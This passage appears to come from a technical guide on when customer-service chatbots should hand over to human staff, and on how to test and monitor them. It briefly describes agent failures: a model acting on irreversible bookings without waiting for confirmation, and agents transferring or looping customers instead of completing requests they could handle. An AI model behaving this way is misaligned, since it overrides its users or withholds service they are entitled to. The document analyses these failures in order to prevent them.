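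In the restaurant tasks, a wrong API call takes up about as much of the user's time as a request to rephrase. An LLM agent that cancels the wrong order may do lasting damage, so it should hold back much more often.

The calculation changes slightly when the alternative is a person, because staff time costs money whether or not the chatbot would have been right. Let $p$ be the probability that the chatbot's planned action is right and $H$ the cost of a transfer. If the person always gets it right, transferring is cheaper when $(1-p)W>H$, or

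$$p<1-\frac{H}{W}$$

Suppose a transfer costs $5. If a wrong action costs $10, the chatbot should act whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong action costs $200, the chatbot should act only when $p$, the probability that the action is right, is above 97.5%. If a wrong action costs less than $5, the chatbot should never transfer just to avoid one.

This rule works only if $p$ is reliable, and a model's own confidence may be far off. The developer can check it on labelled transcripts by taking the actions the model chose with about 95% confidence and counting how many were right.

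Asking the customer to confirm an action is often less trouble than either mistake. The booking software should require confirmation before anything irreversible, because Bao and colleagues found that a model may go ahead without waiting for the answer.

### Transfer to a person

In *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog with Maximal User Task Success and Minimal Human Agent Use*, Rajendran, Ganhotra and Polymenakos (2019) trained a dialogue system with a classifier that chooses, before each response, whether the system or a human agent should answer. Training rewards correct answers and discourages unnecessary transfers. When the human answers, that answer becomes a new training example, so the system should need less help with similar turns later. They tested the method on restaurant dialogues with kinds of user behaviour that were absent from training. The dataset's correct responses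 stood in for the human's answers, so the experiment cannot show how well real staff take over a conversation that has already gone wrong.

In an experiment, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups for 17 days. One group handled every chat themselves. The other supervised an LLM agent on standardised requests and handled the rest themselves. A monitoring program alerted supervisors when a request exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated, and supervisors could also step in unprompted. Wang and colleagues compared each of the agent's 11,069 chats with a similar chat handled entirely by a person.

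| Reason for the transfer | Share of chats (%) | Duration (%) | Repeat contacts (points) | Rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the agent's abilities | 44 | +21 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Frustrated customer | 9 | +50 | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Supervisor's own decision | 12 | +10 | −3.2 | −0.52 |
| No transfer | 35 | −48 | No clear change | −0.86 |

*Difference from similar chats without the agent. The durations convert the published logarithmic coefficients to percentages.*

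Transfers worked well when the agent met a request it could not handle. The chats took about a fifth longer, but customers were as satisfied as those who had talked only to a person. When customers were transferred because they were frustrated, ratings fell by nearly a point and more customers had to make contact again. Repeat contacts fell after supervisors stepped in on their own, but this evidence is weaker because the fall is not significant at the usual 5% level.

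Timing probably explains part of the difference. Judging from the published averages, customers had exchanged about seven rounds of messages with the agent before a transfer for frustration, and three before a transfer for a request beyond its abilities. Wang and colleagues also think that workers put less effort into conversations that seemed beyond repair. Workers did send fewer messages in these chats, but the gap was modest, with an average of 8.9 compared with 10.0.

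Another possible reason is that the comparison chats had calmer customers. Frustration develops during a conversation, so matching chats on what was known about the customer, the worker and the problem may not make them equally difficult. Some of the 0.93 points may therefore come from more difficult customers rather than late help. Even so, a developer has little reason to wait for signs of anger, because a correction that the chatbot fails to use, or a question it has asked twice, comes earlier and is easier to detect.

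The last row of the table shows that measuring only whether problems get solved can miss a drop in customer satisfaction. Without a transfer, chats took about half as long and led to no more repeat contacts, yet customers rated them much lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent's style of communication was the reason. Only 17% of chats in the whole experiment received a rating, so the size of the effect among customers who left no rating is unknown. However, supervisors' ratings rose by 0.09 points on the chats they handled entirely themselves.

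A chatbot can also ask a person for help without handing over the conversation. In an example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one. The AI agent asks a human colleague a short question with a fixed set of answers, then finishes the task itself. This takes the colleague much less time than a full transfer.

Too many transfers to a human defeat the purpose of the chatbot. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) lists "premature or looping human transfer" among agents' failures. This category covers agents that transfer a customer when they could have completed or refused the request themselves, and agents that trap the customer by invoking the transfer repeatedly.

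*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for the transfers made by an LLM agent that questions distressed customers and directs them to the right help. As with OOD detection, the precision depends on the mix of customers. If half of the customers in a test needed a person, 90% precision and recall would mean the agent transferred 10% of the others needlessly. With the same error rates in a service where only 5% of customers need a person, about 32% of the agent's transfers would be right.

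### Drive-through orders at McDonald's and Taco Bell

Fast-food drive-throughs are a close commercial equivalent of the restaurant tasks, because the system collects a few details and places an order. McDonald's began testing voice ordering with IBM in October 2021 and used it in about 100 restaurants before ending the test in 2024, according to Nation's Restaurant News. CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders — for now* reports that some customers said the system got even simple orders wrong. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* describes customers posting misunderstood orders on social media. These posts show that the system failed, but not how often, or whether the fault lay in the speech recogniser or a later component.

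Taco Bell's trouble is easier to interpret. By 2025 the chain had voice ordering in over 500 restaurants. The BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* describes one video in which a customer seemingly crashed the system by ordering 18,000 cups of water, and another in which a man grew angrier as it kept asking him to add drinks. Cyber Daily's *Taco Bell weighs up AI rollback as drive-through ordering delivers mixed results* (2025) reports that the first man ordered the water to force a human to take over.

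The water order was fluent and asked for something the restaurant serves, so an OOD detector would probably have accepted it. Testing with only plausible quantities would probably have missed the problem too. An ordinary quantity limit in the ordering software would have caught it without any machine learning. The customer's wish to reach a person suggests another gap, because he would have had no reason to invent an absurd order if the system had transferred people on request. Every test set should include "Can I talk to someone?" as a valid request.

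The drinks question looks more like a failure to register an answer. The video alone can't show whether the system misheard the refusal or followed a script that required another offer. Either way, a rule against asking the same optional question twice would have limited the damage.

Alex Susskind, a Cornell professor who studies restaurant technology, telephoned a pizzeria to order one large pizza, half pepperoni and half plain cheese. The AI assistant kept treating the order as two pizzas despite repeated corrections. With no easy way to reach an employee, Susskind went to the pizzeria. *Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the staff blamed a bug, which the restaurant later fixed. The order mentioned two toppings, much as a self-correction can mention two cuisines, but here the customer wanted both.

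Both chains are still pursuing the technology. Taco Bell had it in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states by July 2026 (Revell, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*, 2026). McDonald's began testing a Google-powered system, ArchIQ, at five US restaurants. A franchise owner said that 90% of ArchIQ's orders needed no human (ABC News, *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus*, 2026). McDonald's plans to start the US rollout in 2027 (PYMNTS, *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru*, 2026).

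An independent figure is much lower. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that when mystery shoppers tested Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, AI completed 40% of the orders it took without staff help, twice the previous year's rate. The shoppers visited other chains and may have placed harder orders than usual, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

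Neither figure measures accuracy. An order that the system gets wrong without anyone noticing counts as completed without staff, while a correct order that an employee double-checks does not. Sataua gives McDonald's claim as more than 90% accuracy, which would be different from completing 90% of orders without human help. A better measure for comparing such systems would be the share of orders that were both correct and completed without staff.

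### Tests before launch

The best test set comes from transcripts of the service itself, with the hesitations, typing errors and abandoned requests left in. Old chats with human staff are a reasonable start, but people write more bluntly to chatbots, so the test set should include messages from a small trial early on. Keeping the most recent weeks of transcripts for testing, and out of the training data, also tests the model on products and problems that are new to it.

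A general ranking of models is a poor guide to how well a chatbot will perform in a particular domain. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models with simulated users in several domains. MiniMax M3 scored highest of all the models for health consultations (62) but lowest for customer service (23). Gemini 3.8 scored highest for customer service (94) but only 46 for health. The benchmark also repeats each task with users who differ in how they behave and what they need, and with a neutral user for comparison. A developer can copy this design to find out which customers a chatbot serves badly.

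Noisy tests should use the same tasks as the clean ones, as bAbI+ did, so that a difference in scores comes from the noise. Reusing the tasks also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a chatbot completes 80% of 200 clean tasks and 70% of their noisy versions, with 30 tasks completed only in the clean version and 10 only in the noisy one. The 10-point drop has a margin of error of about 6 points. If the two tests used different tasks, the margin would be about 8 points.

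OOD turns and noisy valid turns need separate scores because a change can improve performance on one and damage it on the other, as turn dropout did with the standard HCN. A developer who looked only at the model's overall accuracy would have missed the damage.

Rare kinds of turn also need more examples than a random sample provides. If 2% of turns are OOD, 1,000 random turns contain about 20, and a measured detection rate of 75% would have a margin of error of 19 points. With 200 OOD turns the margin is 6 points. The developer can collect those 200 deliberately, score each kind of turn separately, and then weight the scores by how common each kind is in service:

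$$\text{expected accuracy}=\sum_k w_k\,a_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of turns of kind $k$ and $a_k$ is the accuracy on them. If the shares after launch differ from those assumed, the developer can update the estimate without running a new test.

### Monitoring after launch

A gradual launch lets the company compare customers who get the chatbot with similar customers who don't, as Alibaba did. The comparison should cover both ratings and repeat contacts.

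A rising rate of fallbacks or transfers in a running chatbot shows that something has changed. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* suggests that frequent abstentions may reveal missing tools, gaps in the knowledge base or unclear policies. But the same rate can have different causes. If the detector in the earlier example rejects 7.4% of turns, the rates assumed there imply that 2% of turns are OOD. If it rejects 5% of valid turns instead of the assumed 6%, then 3.4% are OOD. Someone has to read a sample of the rejected messages to find out which explanation is right.

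A low transfer rate can also be a bad sign, since the chatbot may be failing to transfer customers who need a person. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a customer support assistant that records a reason code with every transfer. Its developers can then look for missed transfers by type of risk and by language, since a good overall average might hide them.

One way to catch both errors is to have a language model answer two questions about each sampled conversation, as in *SCOPE: Compiling Natural-Language Policies into Neurosymbolic Predicate Programs* (2026), which is unrelated to the OOD detector of the same name. The first is whether a transfer was warranted, judged from the whole conversation, and the second is whether the chatbot made one, judged from its last reply. The chatbot passes if the answers match. Giving the customer a phone number doesn't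 count as a transfer, so the chatbot can't pass by sending people away. People should check some of the verdicts, because the language model may misjudge the same unusual messages that confused the chatbot.

New kinds of turn are the hardest to find because the chatbot may answer them confidently and wrongly. In the 2% example, the detector misses 50 OOD turns, which are hidden among 9,262 accepted ones. A random sample of 500 accepted turns would contain about three. More generally, if a kind of turn occurs in a share $\rho$ of conversations, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one is

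$$1-(1-\rho)^n$$

A turn that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 conversations. Turns this rare still matter in a large service. The burger chain Checkers & Rally's takes 1.1 million orders a month by voice AI, according to PYMNTS, so a problem in one order in 1,000 would affect 1,100 orders a month.

Few companies will read 3,000 transcripts at a time, so most of the sample should come from conversations with a warning sign. Useful signs include a repeated message, a correction, a fallback reply, an unusually long exchange and a second contact within a week. A smaller random sample is still needed to find failures that show none of these signs, such as a wrong booking that the customer has not noticed yet.

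When a chatbot fails on a new kind of turn, the developer should add it to the test set before trying to fix the failure, along with a few similar turns that need a different response. For example, a fix for absurd quantities needs a test with a large but genuine office order.
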